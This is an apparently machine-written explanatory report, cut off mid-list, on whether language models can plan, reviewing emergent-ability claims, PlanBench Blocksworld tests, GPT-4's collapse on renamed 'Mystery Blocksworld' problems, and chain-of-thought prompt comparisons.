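# Emergent reasoning in language models, tested on classical planning problems

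## The claim of emergent reasoning, and why planning problems test it

In 2022, researchers began to claim that large language models could solve problems that take several dependent steps, although nobody had designed the models to do so. This claimed ability is called emergent reasoning. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from huge quantities of mostly web text. Researchers have disputed since then whether this training also enables models to plan, which means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one.

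Much of the evidence comes from classical planning problems, which are formal puzzles with exact rules. Researchers in automated planning have tested search programs on them since the early 1970s. A computer can generate as many new puzzles as needed and check every answer, so no person has to judge the plans. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 failed about two thirds of a set of small block-stacking problems. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving more competition problems than the winning planners, and the debate had moved from whether language models can produce correct plans to how they do it.

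### What the papers of 2022 and 2023 claimed

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of cases. For instance, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored close to zero on a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, but the version with 13 billion scored clearly above chance.

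One case in the survey shows the risk of reading too much into a model's failure. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

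Work on chain-of-thought prompting connected this definition to reasoning, which the definition itself does not mention. Chain-of-thought prompting is asking a model for intermediate steps or showing it worked examples that contain them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight such examples before each arithmetic question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples with only final answers, but when the examples included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the method raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical steps, which is why the paper describes the effect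 as emergent.

The same experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. When the researchers had the model print a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering, accuracy stayed at about the baseline, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. Reasoning placed after the answer did not help either. The researchers also read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning correct in all but two. But Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". They also acknowledged that some of their symbolic tasks were toy problems, because the worked examples already contained the whole procedure and the model only had to repeat it with new symbols.

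Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, then prompted the model a second time to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. The sentence also helped on symbolic and logical puzzles, though not on common-sense questions. The researchers suggested that simple prompting might extract "high-level, multi-task broad cognitive capabilities".

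Some of that improvement came from the format of the answers. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model without step-by-step prompting scored 12.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the sentence used to extract the answer raised the score to 53.8% with no reasoning added. Answer format explains less of the arithmetic gains, since the same change raised the GSM8K baseline only from 10.4% to 12.5%. But the arithmetic gains still don't establish the broad cognitive capabilities claimed for these models, because word problems with worked solutions are common on the web, and a model could do well by fitting new numbers into a familiar solution pattern.

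In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues extended the discussion to GPT-4, and also recorded failures in arithmetic, summarisation, and writing poems and stories. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites these alongside failures that other groups had found on planning tasks, and tries to make precise a common suspicion that a system which produces one token at a time is badly suited to planning. Critics usually say that a model cannot backtrack, because it cannot erase what it has written, whereas a planner that reaches a dead end can return to an earlier choice. The paper argues that this criticism conflates how a model writes with how it learns. It also acknowledges that training on intermediate steps can make some otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable.

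All these claims concern what this report calls standard models, which write long reasoning before they answer only if a prompt asks for it. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write such reasoning by default, so it is not accurate to say that nobody built those models to reason.

### Whether the jumps are real

A sudden rise on a graph can come from the scoring. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how with a short calculation. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a marker accepts an answer of *L* tokens only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

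accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

If *p* rises slowly and smoothly as models grow, accuracy on long answers will stay near zero for most of that growth and then rise sharply. The paper includes the caveat that errors are not really independent, but its predicted curves look much like the published ones.

The researchers then rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved steadily with size, and a larger set of test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

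Wei and colleagues had already warned in their survey that exact matching may disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was improving even in small models whose scores were flat. They thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string right. But multiple-choice grading can also produce jumps, because it awards one point when the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA by the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

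*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave a better reply. It followed models through training on two large sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only after the training loss, the model's error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain threshold. Using a continuous metric did not remove the tipping point. However, the results were plotted against loss rather than the number of parameters, so they support a sharp change but don't show that it was unpredictable. By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported cases, while others show up in continuous measures and in the internal workings of a single model during training. The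 remaining dispute is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden under a binary metric and gradual under a finer one.

The objection matters a good deal for planning because one illegal action makes the whole plan fail. If each action has an 80% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a plan of six actions works 26% of the time. At 95% per action, it works 74% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per action between two generations of a model could therefore look like a change from failure to success. Partial credit does not obviously solve this. Most problems have several valid plans, so counting the differences from a single reference plan penalises correct alternatives, and a plan with five of its six actions right may still leave the blocks in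 the wrong place.

A low score on planning problems therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and a steep rise does not prove that the model has gained a new one. Comparisons between two versions of the same problem are safer. If researchers change only the names in a problem, both versions need plans of equal length and are scored identically, so the exponent can only magnify an existing difference between them.

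### Classical planning problems

Early studies of planning by language models mostly used everyday tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen or planning a wedding. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can tell from such tasks whether a model is planning or retrieving what it has read. The group, based mainly at Arizona State University, built the PlanBench test suite in response, and it became the usual benchmark. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) divide planning into two jobs: discovering which actions are available and what they do, and then selecting and ordering some of them so that they reach the goal without interfering with one another. Web text is a rich source of information for the first job. A wedding plan involves little beyond that job, and human readers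 tend to forgive a plausible plan that nobody could carry out. If the prompt lists every action with its exact conditions, the model has only the second job left to do.

A classical planning problem does this formally, with no chance events and no hidden information. It consists of an initial state, a goal, and a domain, which is a kind of problem with its own set of actions. A particular initial state and goal in a domain make up one instance. The standard language for writing these problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

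A state is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set is false. Each action has

- preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it,
- add effects, the facts it makes true,
- delete effects, the facts it makes false.

Taking an allowed action in state *s* produces the new state

*s′* = (*s* − deletes) ∪ adds

and everything the action does not mention stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains all the goal facts.

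Blocksworld, the domain behind most of the experiments, has one hand that moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. The table has room for everything. In the version that PlanBench uses there are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
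| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. In PDDL, the conditions for pick-up are `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block.

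### A three-block example

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal, written formally as on(A, B) and on(B, C), is a tower with A on B and B on C, and it can be reached in six actions.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B), handempty |
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | holding(C), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B) |
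| 2 | put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | holding(A), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(B) |
| 6 | stack(A, B) | on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

In step 1, unstacking C from A requires on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty, which are all in the starting state. The action deletes those three facts and adds holding(C) and clear(A). The facts about B do not change.

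The instance, which Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s, is famous in the field because the obvious approach of achieving the two goals one after the other fails. Suppose a program starts with the goal of putting A on B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B, which takes four actions. It then has to take A off again to move B onto C, which undoes the first goal.

The reverse order fails too. The program can immediately put B on C in two actions, but C is still on A, so it must take B off again to reach A. The program can recover from either order, but the whole plan then takes ten actions instead of six. The six-action plan starts with an action that achieves neither goal. To find it, a solver has to consider which facts each action deletes and how that affects later steps. A model that only recognizes which moves look like progress will tend to put A on B, or B on C, too soon.

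### Planners, validators and how hard the problems are

A planner is a conventional search program that takes a domain and an instance and looks for a valid plan. Starting from the initial state, it finds the allowed actions, computes the states they lead to, and repeats this from the most promising ones. Many planners estimate how promising a state is by solving an easier problem in which actions delete no facts. The program does not use the meanings of the action and fact names. Well-known planners include Fast Downward and LAMA.

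Checking a plan is much less work than finding one. A validator, usually the program VAL, starts from the initial state and applies the update rule action by action, as in the table above. It reports any action whose preconditions do not hold and any goal fact missing at the end. PlanBench translates a model's English ("stack the orange block on top of the blue block") into formal actions, then runs the validator.

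In general, deciding whether a planning problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The University of Alberta's course notes *Automated Planning* report the common belief that this class is much harder than the better-known NP-complete problems. With *n* possible facts there can be 2^*n* states, and the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, needs 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, or more than a million for 20 disks.

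Blocksworld is an exception because its ordinary instances can all be solved without search, by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block. In the three-block example it produces the six-action plan, because building from the bottom up never puts a block where it will be in the way. By the mid-1990s, programs using refinements of this method could solve instances with ten thousand blocks in a second. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard even when the goal fixes the position of every block, as Gupta and Nau proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991), but most tests of language models require only a valid plan. A high score on Blocksworld therefore shows that a model can follow the rules and keep track of the state, or that it has learned the table-first method. It is poor evidence that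 the model can search, which has to be tested in domains without such a shortcut.

The usual instances are also tiny. PlanBench's Blocksworld set has three to five blocks. Five labelled blocks can stand on a table in 501 ways: 120 as a single tower, 240 as two towers, 120 as three, 20 as four, and one with every block on the table. There are another 365 states in which the hand is holding a block. A program can list them all instantly. With ten blocks the count is 58,941,091, and the running time of a search that ignores the shortcut starts to matter.

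A second difficulty with small instances is contamination, the presence of test problems or close variants in a model's training data. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin include the instance worked above and its solution, which takes three moves because the slides treat lifting a block and setting it down as one action. A model that solves this instance may have seen the answer in training. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) faced the same problem in testing ChatGPT on the Tower of Hanoi with three disks. The researchers thought it very likely that solutions were in the training data, so they rewrote the puzzle as a task about water-filtering platforms, and in one variant told the model that it was not the Tower of Hanoi. Generating random instances helps avoid exact copies but does less about close variants, because three blocks have only 13 arrangements and many random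 instances differ only in which block has which colour.

### Two readings of a correct plan

When a language model produces a valid plan, it may have retrieved a familiar pattern. For example, the words "block", "table" and "stack" may lead it to adapt text about people stacking blocks. Or it may have reasoned from the stated rules, checking preconditions and updating an internal or written record of the state, roughly as a validator does. The first version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* treated it as unsettled whether these networks learn causal models of the world or only find patterns. A model could also combine retrieval and reasoning by recalling a textbook's unstack-and-rebuild recipe and then applying it with careful attention to the rules.

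One valid plan cannot separate the two, so experimenters change the problem in ways that ought to affect only one of them.

Researchers can rename the actions and facts in a planning problem without changing its structure. In Mystery Blocksworld, for example, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Drew McDermott brought such domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planners were not relying on built-in knowledge of particular domains. Renaming makes no difference to a planner. Valmeekam and colleagues write that reasoning from the rules "should be robust to name change", whereas retrieval should fail because it depends on the familiar names. The results are easiest to interpret when performance either holds steady or collapses. A moderate drop is harder to interpret because misleading words may cause slips even in a system that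 follows the rules, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies those slips. If accuracy per action falls from 95% to 85%, success on six-action plans falls from 74% to 38%. Success can also mislead once a renamed domain has been public long enough to enter the training data, so new names are a safer test.

**Enlarging** a problem by adding blocks makes plans longer and its states less likely to appear in any textbook. Retrieval should break down soon after problems outgrow the examples in the training text. If a system follows the rules with occasional slips, its success rate should fall as *p*^*L*, where *p* is the chance of getting each action right and *L* is the number of actions. At 95% per action, success drops from 74% on plans of six actions to 36% on plans of twenty, with no change of method. A falling score therefore counts against reasoning only if it falls faster than the error rate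 per action would predict. In Blocksworld, extra blocks mainly test whether a system can keep applying the same method over more steps.

**Making the problem unsolvable.** Adding on(C, A) to the goal of the three-block example makes the goal circular, with A on B, B on C and C on A. No plan can achieve it, because every tower needs a bottom block. Nearly all planning problems in books and on the web have solutions, so a model that relies on retrieval should confidently give a plan anyway. A system that reasons from the rules should detect the contradiction, or at least report that it could not reach the goal. But the answer "no plan exists" is weak evidence of reasoning unless the same model also finds plans for solvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave this answer for most of the renamed Blocksworld instances, all of which were solvable.

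## GPT-3 to GPT-4 on Blocksworld and Logistics (2023)

The Arizona State group ran the first systematic test of these claims on classical planning problems. In February 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues reported that BLOOM, an open-source model, and two versions of GPT-3 found valid plans only about 3% of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later, and the group added it to the study. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld instances, but almost none after the researchers renamed the actions and facts. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning.

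### How the group tested the models

The main test set has 600 randomly generated Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks. Their shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions. The group also generated 200 instances of Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within a city and airplanes carry them between cities. Each city has one truck and one airport, so a package may have to travel by truck, then by plane, then by a second truck.

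Every prompt began with the domain's rules, either in PDDL or in plain English ("I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time"). Zero-shot prompts gave the initial state and goal and asked for a plan. One-shot prompts first showed a different instance with its solution. VAL checked the answer. In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their translation program could not extract a plan from it.

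The researchers ran each prompt once at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. In practice, OpenAI's models still vary a little at that setting, so a difference of a few instances between two conditions is too small to be meaningful.

The study also tested GPT-4 with the planner LPG and with error messages from VAL, but the results below are for models alone.

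### What the models solved

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the older models on fewer kinds of prompt, hence the gaps in these counts of valid plans:

| Domain and prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, English, one-shot (of 600) | 6 | 41 | 37 | 206 |
| Blocksworld, English, zero-shot | – | – | 8 | 210 |
| Blocksworld, PDDL, one-shot | – | – | 12 | 75 |
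| Blocksworld, PDDL, zero-shot | – | – | 12 | 106 |
| Logistics, English, one-shot (of 200) | – | 3 | 1 | 28 |
| Logistics, English, zero-shot | – | – | 1 | 15 |
| Logistics, PDDL, one-shot | – | – | 1 | 28 |
| Logistics, PDDL, zero-shot | – | – | 0 | 11 |

InstructGPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5 is the model behind the original ChatGPT. BLOOM solved 4 of the 250 Blocksworld instances it received. In the study's summary, GPT-4 averaged about 12%, but that figure includes the renamed domains. On ordinary Blocksworld in English, GPT-4 solved 34% or 35% of instances.

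All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps like the one in the Blocksworld row, where the count goes from 6 to 206 within one family of models and could, viewed alone, be called an emergent ability. If a typical plan takes six actions and errors are independent, a rise from 1% to 34% requires accuracy per action to go from about 46% to 84%, which is a large improvement but not a sudden one.

However, further results suggest that GPT-4 was not following the rules with occasional slips. A system that gets 84% of its actions right should solve about 70% of the instances that need two actions and about 6% of those that need sixteen. The researchers compared the shortest plan lengths for all instances with those for the instances GPT-4 solved, and found that instances with short solutions were not clearly easier for it. They judged this from charts, without a statistical test. If the pattern is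 real, most of GPT-4's failures were not caused by small errors adding up.

The choice between English and PDDL also mattered. GPT-4's zero-shot score on Blocksworld fell from 210 in English to 106 in PDDL, even though PDDL states the rules more exactly and keeps familiar names such as `pick-up` and `ontable`. A model that had learned from ordinary text about blocks might well behave this way. But GPT-4's one-shot score on Logistics was 28 in both formats, so PDDL did not always lower the score.

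The researchers also retested the instances that InstructGPT-3 had solved, using a different worked example in the prompt. Accuracy fell, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. The test is weak because it included only instances the model had already solved. If some of those successes were lucky, any change to the prompt would lower the score, and the test left out the failed instances that the new example would have helped the model solve.

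Training on the task helped GPT-3 more than the study's discussion suggests. The group fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 1,000 solved Blocksworld instances, separate from the test set, keeping a fifth of them for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test instances, compared with 6 for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as a limited effect, and 20% is poor for a domain with such a simple general method. However, they used OpenAI's default settings and showed the model only initial states, goals and finished plans, so the result is weak evidence of how well a network could learn to plan from more examples or from text that tracks the state. In their February report, the group had written that there was no reason in advance to expect networks trained directly on action sequences to do badly.

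### The human comparison

To check that the instances were easy for people, the researchers recruited 50 participants online and gave each one a random instance from the 600. Participants received the same domain description as the models, along with a worked example. Of the 50, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the task did not require this. Each of the 11 invalid plans contained an action that was not allowed at that step.

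Fifty people are a small sample, but GPT-4's score is well outside the margin of error for the human success rate, roughly 65% to 87%. In a further study, a similar share of people succeeded without help (39 of 49). Of the 48 people who received GPT-4's plan as a suggestion, 33 succeeded, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

However, the instructions for human participants recommended pen and paper and offered a bonus for a valid plan, whereas the zero-shot prompts told GPT-4 to give only the actions. People might also make more mistakes if they had to recite a plan immediately. But GPT-4's being unable to write out its work cannot explain much of the gap, because it solved only 214 instances with a chain-of-thought prompt that had it write out the state before and after each action.

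The comparison therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 was worse than most people at these problems. Valmeekam and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that it confirmed language models "can't plan even in a simple common sense domain". Two hundred valid plans are hard to reconcile with "can't" unless something other than planning produced them, a possibility the renaming test was used to examine.

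### Where the plans went wrong

A plan can fail because of one misplaced action or because it has little to do with the goal. To find out which was more common, the researchers rescored GPT-4's plans under relaxed rules. The three-block example from the previous section, with C on A and a goal of A on B on C, shows what the relaxations do:

- **Ignoring preconditions** allows any action at any time. The hand could pick up A while C was still on top of it.
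- **Ignoring delete effects** means that a fact stays true once an action has made it true. A plan that put A on B and later took it off again would still satisfy that goal.
- **Ignoring both** leaves almost nothing to get right. The two actions stack(A, B) and stack(B, C) would pass in either order.

More plans passed as the scoring became more lenient, but about 39% of all plans still failed with both kinds of rule ignored. Under that scoring, a plan fails only if some goal fact is false at the start and no action in the plan ever produces it. In most cases, the goal was to have one block on top of another, and GPT-4 never put it there. Difficulties with ordering, or with one goal undoing another, cannot explain these failures. They look more like a failure to connect the goal with the action that achieves it, a step that requires no search.

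PlanBench gives more evidence of this. It contains about 26,250 prompts, and besides asking for plans it tests several related abilities. The counts below are for one-shot Blocksworld prompts, except that plan verification used three examples. They are out of 600 unless stated otherwise:

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a valid plan | 206 | 41 |
| Find the cheapest plan | 198 | 35 |
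| Judge a given plan and identify any fault | 352 | 72 |
| Predict the state after a given series of actions | 191 | 4 |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 | 40 |
| Extend the repeated pattern in an example plan (of 500) | 141 | 49 |
| Reuse the opening part of the example plan | 392 | 102 |
| Solve the example again with its goals reordered | 461 | 467 |
| Solve the example again with only part of its goal | 522 | 467 |
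| Solve the example again with its partial goal completed | 348 | 363 |

To predict a state, the model only has to apply the effects of a given sequence of allowed actions in order, without choosing any. GPT-4 predicted the final state correctly in 191 of 600 cases, about as often as it found a plan. This weakens one explanation the group offers for the poor results, that language models cannot search through combinations of actions. Blocksworld does not require such a search, and GPT-4 also had trouble tracking the effects of actions, which a search depends on.

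GPT-4's results on the task with reordered goals are also hard to explain as simple copying. The example in the prompt already contains a correct plan, so a model that repeated it word for word would solve all 600 instances, but GPT-4 failed on 139.

### Renaming the actions and facts

The renamed domains in the 1998 planning competition were disguised Logistics problems. According to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, Drew McDermott's mystery domain gave objects and actions "semantically useless names".

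Valmeekam and colleagues used the same idea to remove a language model's knowledge of blocks. Their Mystery Blocksworld replaces every action and fact with an unrelated word:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- |
| pick up x | attack x |
| put down x | succumb x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y |
| x is clear | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
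| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding x | pain x |
| x is on y | x craves y |

The three-block example now begins with harmony, planet a, planet b, province b, province c, and object c craving object a. The goal is that object a craves object b and object b craves object c. The solution is the same six-action plan as before:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
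| 1 | unstack C from A | feast object c from object a |
| 2 | put down C | succumb object c |
| 3 | pick up B | attack object b |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome object b from object c |
| 5 | pick up A | attack object a |
| 6 | stack A on B | overcome object a from object b |

Nobody could guess this plan from the meanings of the words, but the prompt contains everything needed to derive it. Feasting c from a requires the facts "c craves a", "province c" and "harmony", which all hold at the start. The action removes these facts and adds "pain c" and "province a".

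In another version the names are random strings. "Pick up", for example, becomes `1jpkithdyjmlikck`. GPT-4's scores out of 600 were:

| Prompt | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, one-shot | 206 | 16 | 11 |
| English, zero-shot | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 | – |
| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 | – |

The study's appendix includes GPT-4's one-shot answers to the same instance in all three versions. A red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Here are the answers, with the renamed ones translated back into ordinary words:

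| Step | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | pick up red | unstack red from blue |
| 2 | put down yellow | stack red on yellow | put down red |
| 3 | unstack red from blue | unstack orange from red | pick up yellow |
| 4 | put down red | put down orange | stack yellow on orange |
| 5 | pick up orange | | |
| 6 | stack orange on red | | |

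The plan in ordinary words is valid, but it takes two more actions than necessary because it moves red to the table first, as the general table-first method would. The plan in misleading words fails at the first step because it tries to pick up red, which is on blue, and "pick up" only works for blocks on the table. The plan in random strings fails at step 3 for the same reason. It uses the four kinds of action in the same order as the worked example in the prompt, but applies them to the wrong blocks. Neither of the renamed plans puts orange on red, so both would fail even under the most lenient scoring.

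The zero-shot scores probably overstate the collapse. In one zero-shot answer in the appendix, GPT-4 mostly listed action names without saying which objects they applied to. That may be partly because it misunderstood the required format, which a worked example would clarify. The fall from 206 to 16 with a worked example is therefore a better measure than the zero-shot fall from 210 to 1, and it is still very large. To produce it under the earlier assumption of six actions and independent errors, accuracy per action would have to drop from 84% to about 55%.

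The renamed prompts printed in the study also contain a mistake. Their rule for "overcome", the renamed version of stacking, makes the "pain" fact both true and false, and omits that a newly stacked object is clear. Under those rules, the six-action plan above fails at its last step because object b never regains its "province". A careful reader could reasonably have concluded that no tower of three blocks was possible. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the group's follow-up, states the rule correctly in its prompts ("LRMs" are reasoning models). GPT-4's scores there are 26 of 600 one-shot and 1 of 600 zero-shot, so the mistake can explain at most a small part of the fall.

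### The inference to pattern matching

Because renaming made such a large difference, the researchers concluded that whatever produced GPT-4's valid plans was "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning". Subbarao Kambhampati, the group's senior researcher, has a more general account of what standard models do, which he and his colleagues call approximate retrieval. On this account, a language model produces text that resembles what it has read in similar contexts, adjusted to fit the prompt, whereas a database returns stored records exactly. Valmeekam and colleagues connect this account with the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. They argue that standard models do well on System 1 tasks but are unlikely to acquire the System 2 abilities that planning needs.

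The retrieval account fits several results besides the renaming test. GPT-4 did about as well on long plans as on short ones, and there is no obvious reason retrieval should get harder as plans get longer, provided the longer plans look familiar. Retrieval also doesn't check whether an action is allowed, which would explain how GPT-4 could "pick up" a block that was sitting on another.

However, this account depends on how loosely "approximate" is defined. The test instances were random, and GPT-4 put the right blocks in the right places in more than two hundred of them. If retrieval includes choosing a suitable recipe, filling in new objects and adding moves where needed, it begins to resemble unreliable reasoning. The account then becomes difficult to refute, because any result can be explained by whether the retrieved text was close enough. Logistics is a partial check, since trucks, packages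 and airports are at least as common in web text as stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved only 14% of Logistics instances with an example and 7.5% without one, so familiar words were clearly not enough.

### How well the inference holds

Misleading words can cause mistakes even in a system that reasons. GPT-4 might have been able to reason about blocks but unable to ignore the associations of words like "attack" and "feast".

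The random strings tested whether misleading meanings caused the collapse, since `1jpkithdyjmlikck` has no meaning that could interfere. GPT-4 solved 11 instances with them one-shot and none zero-shot, slightly fewer than with the misleading words, so interference from misleading meanings is not the main cause.

However, random strings add their own difficulty, because a model reads each sixteen-character string as several tokens and must keep nine such names apart while tracking which facts hold. Short, neutral labels would have been a fairer control. But in the random-string answer described above, GPT-4 copied every name correctly and was wrong about which block was on the table, which suggests that the strings were not the obstacle, at least in that case.

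By September 2024, the best standard model on ordinary Blocksworld, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 376 of the same 600 instances zero-shot but only 5 when the names were misleading, so a low starting point doesn't explain the failures with misleading names either.

In the follow-up study, the group gave GPT-4 a dictionary of the codewords. "Harmony" meant an empty hand, "object a craves object b" meant that block A was on block B, and so on for every action and fact. The group also suggested that GPT-4 could translate the problem into blocks, solve it and translate the answer back. Language models are good at translation, so Valmeekam and colleagues expected most of the gap to close if GPT-4 could combine translation with planning. Its score rose only to 10%, compared with about 35% on the ordinary problems.

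This is the strongest evidence in the two studies that the unfamiliar names were not simply hiding an ability to reason. The dictionary gave GPT-4 everything it needed to turn the problem into one it could solve a third of the time. But it also made the task longer, because GPT-4 had to translate the problem, find a plan and translate every action back, and an error at any point made the answer wrong. The low score shows that GPT-4 could not reliably carry out those steps in sequence, which is a failure of the multi-step reasoning that researchers had claimed for such models. It does not show how GPT-4 arrived at its plans when the words were familiar. Separate prompts for translating and planning would have come closer to showing that.

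GPT-4 also appears to have had some ability to solve the renamed problems. The study's chain-of-thought prompt raised its score on the problems with misleading words from 16 to 53 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues dismiss this as no significant improvement. A score of 9% is bad, but an increase of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The results establish that GPT-4's success at Blocksworld depended heavily on familiar wording. They don't establish whether it was retrieving plans or reasoning in a way that worked only with familiar material. A human baseline on the renamed problems would have helped to separate the two, but all the participants in the 2023 study saw ordinary blocks. People would presumably score below 78% when the actions were called "attack", "succumb" and "feast", even with pen and paper. If they scored 70%, the contrast with GPT-4 would be as stark as the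 researchers believe, but a score of 20% would imply, by the same argument, that people also solve the ordinary version by pattern matching.

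## Chain-of-thought prompts on block-stacking problems (2024), and later prompting methods

GPT-4 may have scored low in 2023 because most of the prompts had it write a plan straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting had more than tripled PaLM's accuracy on mathematical word problems. Valmeekam and colleagues had tried only one prompt of this kind, in which GPT-4 tracked the state and justified each action. It barely helped on ordinary Blocksworld (214 valid plans out of 600, against 206), and with misleading names GPT-4 still solved only 9% of the problems.

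*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared five prompts, because a single failure might only mean that the prompt was bad. It tested a common explanation of why chain-of-thought prompting works, which is that worked examples teach the model a procedure it can apply to new problems. The same procedure can build a tower of three blocks or twenty, so a model that had learned it should manage both.

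### Five prompts, from general to specific

The prompts differ in how many problems their advice covers:

1. "Let's think step by step", added after the problem, applies to anything and gives no information about blocks.
2. The progression proof is essentially the state-tracking prompt of 2023, with two examples. It would work for any PDDL domain, and a program can write the examples. It shows how to check that an action is allowed but never why the planner chose that action over another.
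3. The Blocksworld algorithm is the table-first method, which covers every Blocksworld problem. The resulting plans are never more than twice as long as necessary.
4. The stacking prompt covers only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. It keeps the second half of the algorithm, building the tower, and drops the first.
5. The lexicographic prompt is narrower still, because the blocks in the goal tower are always in alphabetical order. The model only has to keep adding the next letter.

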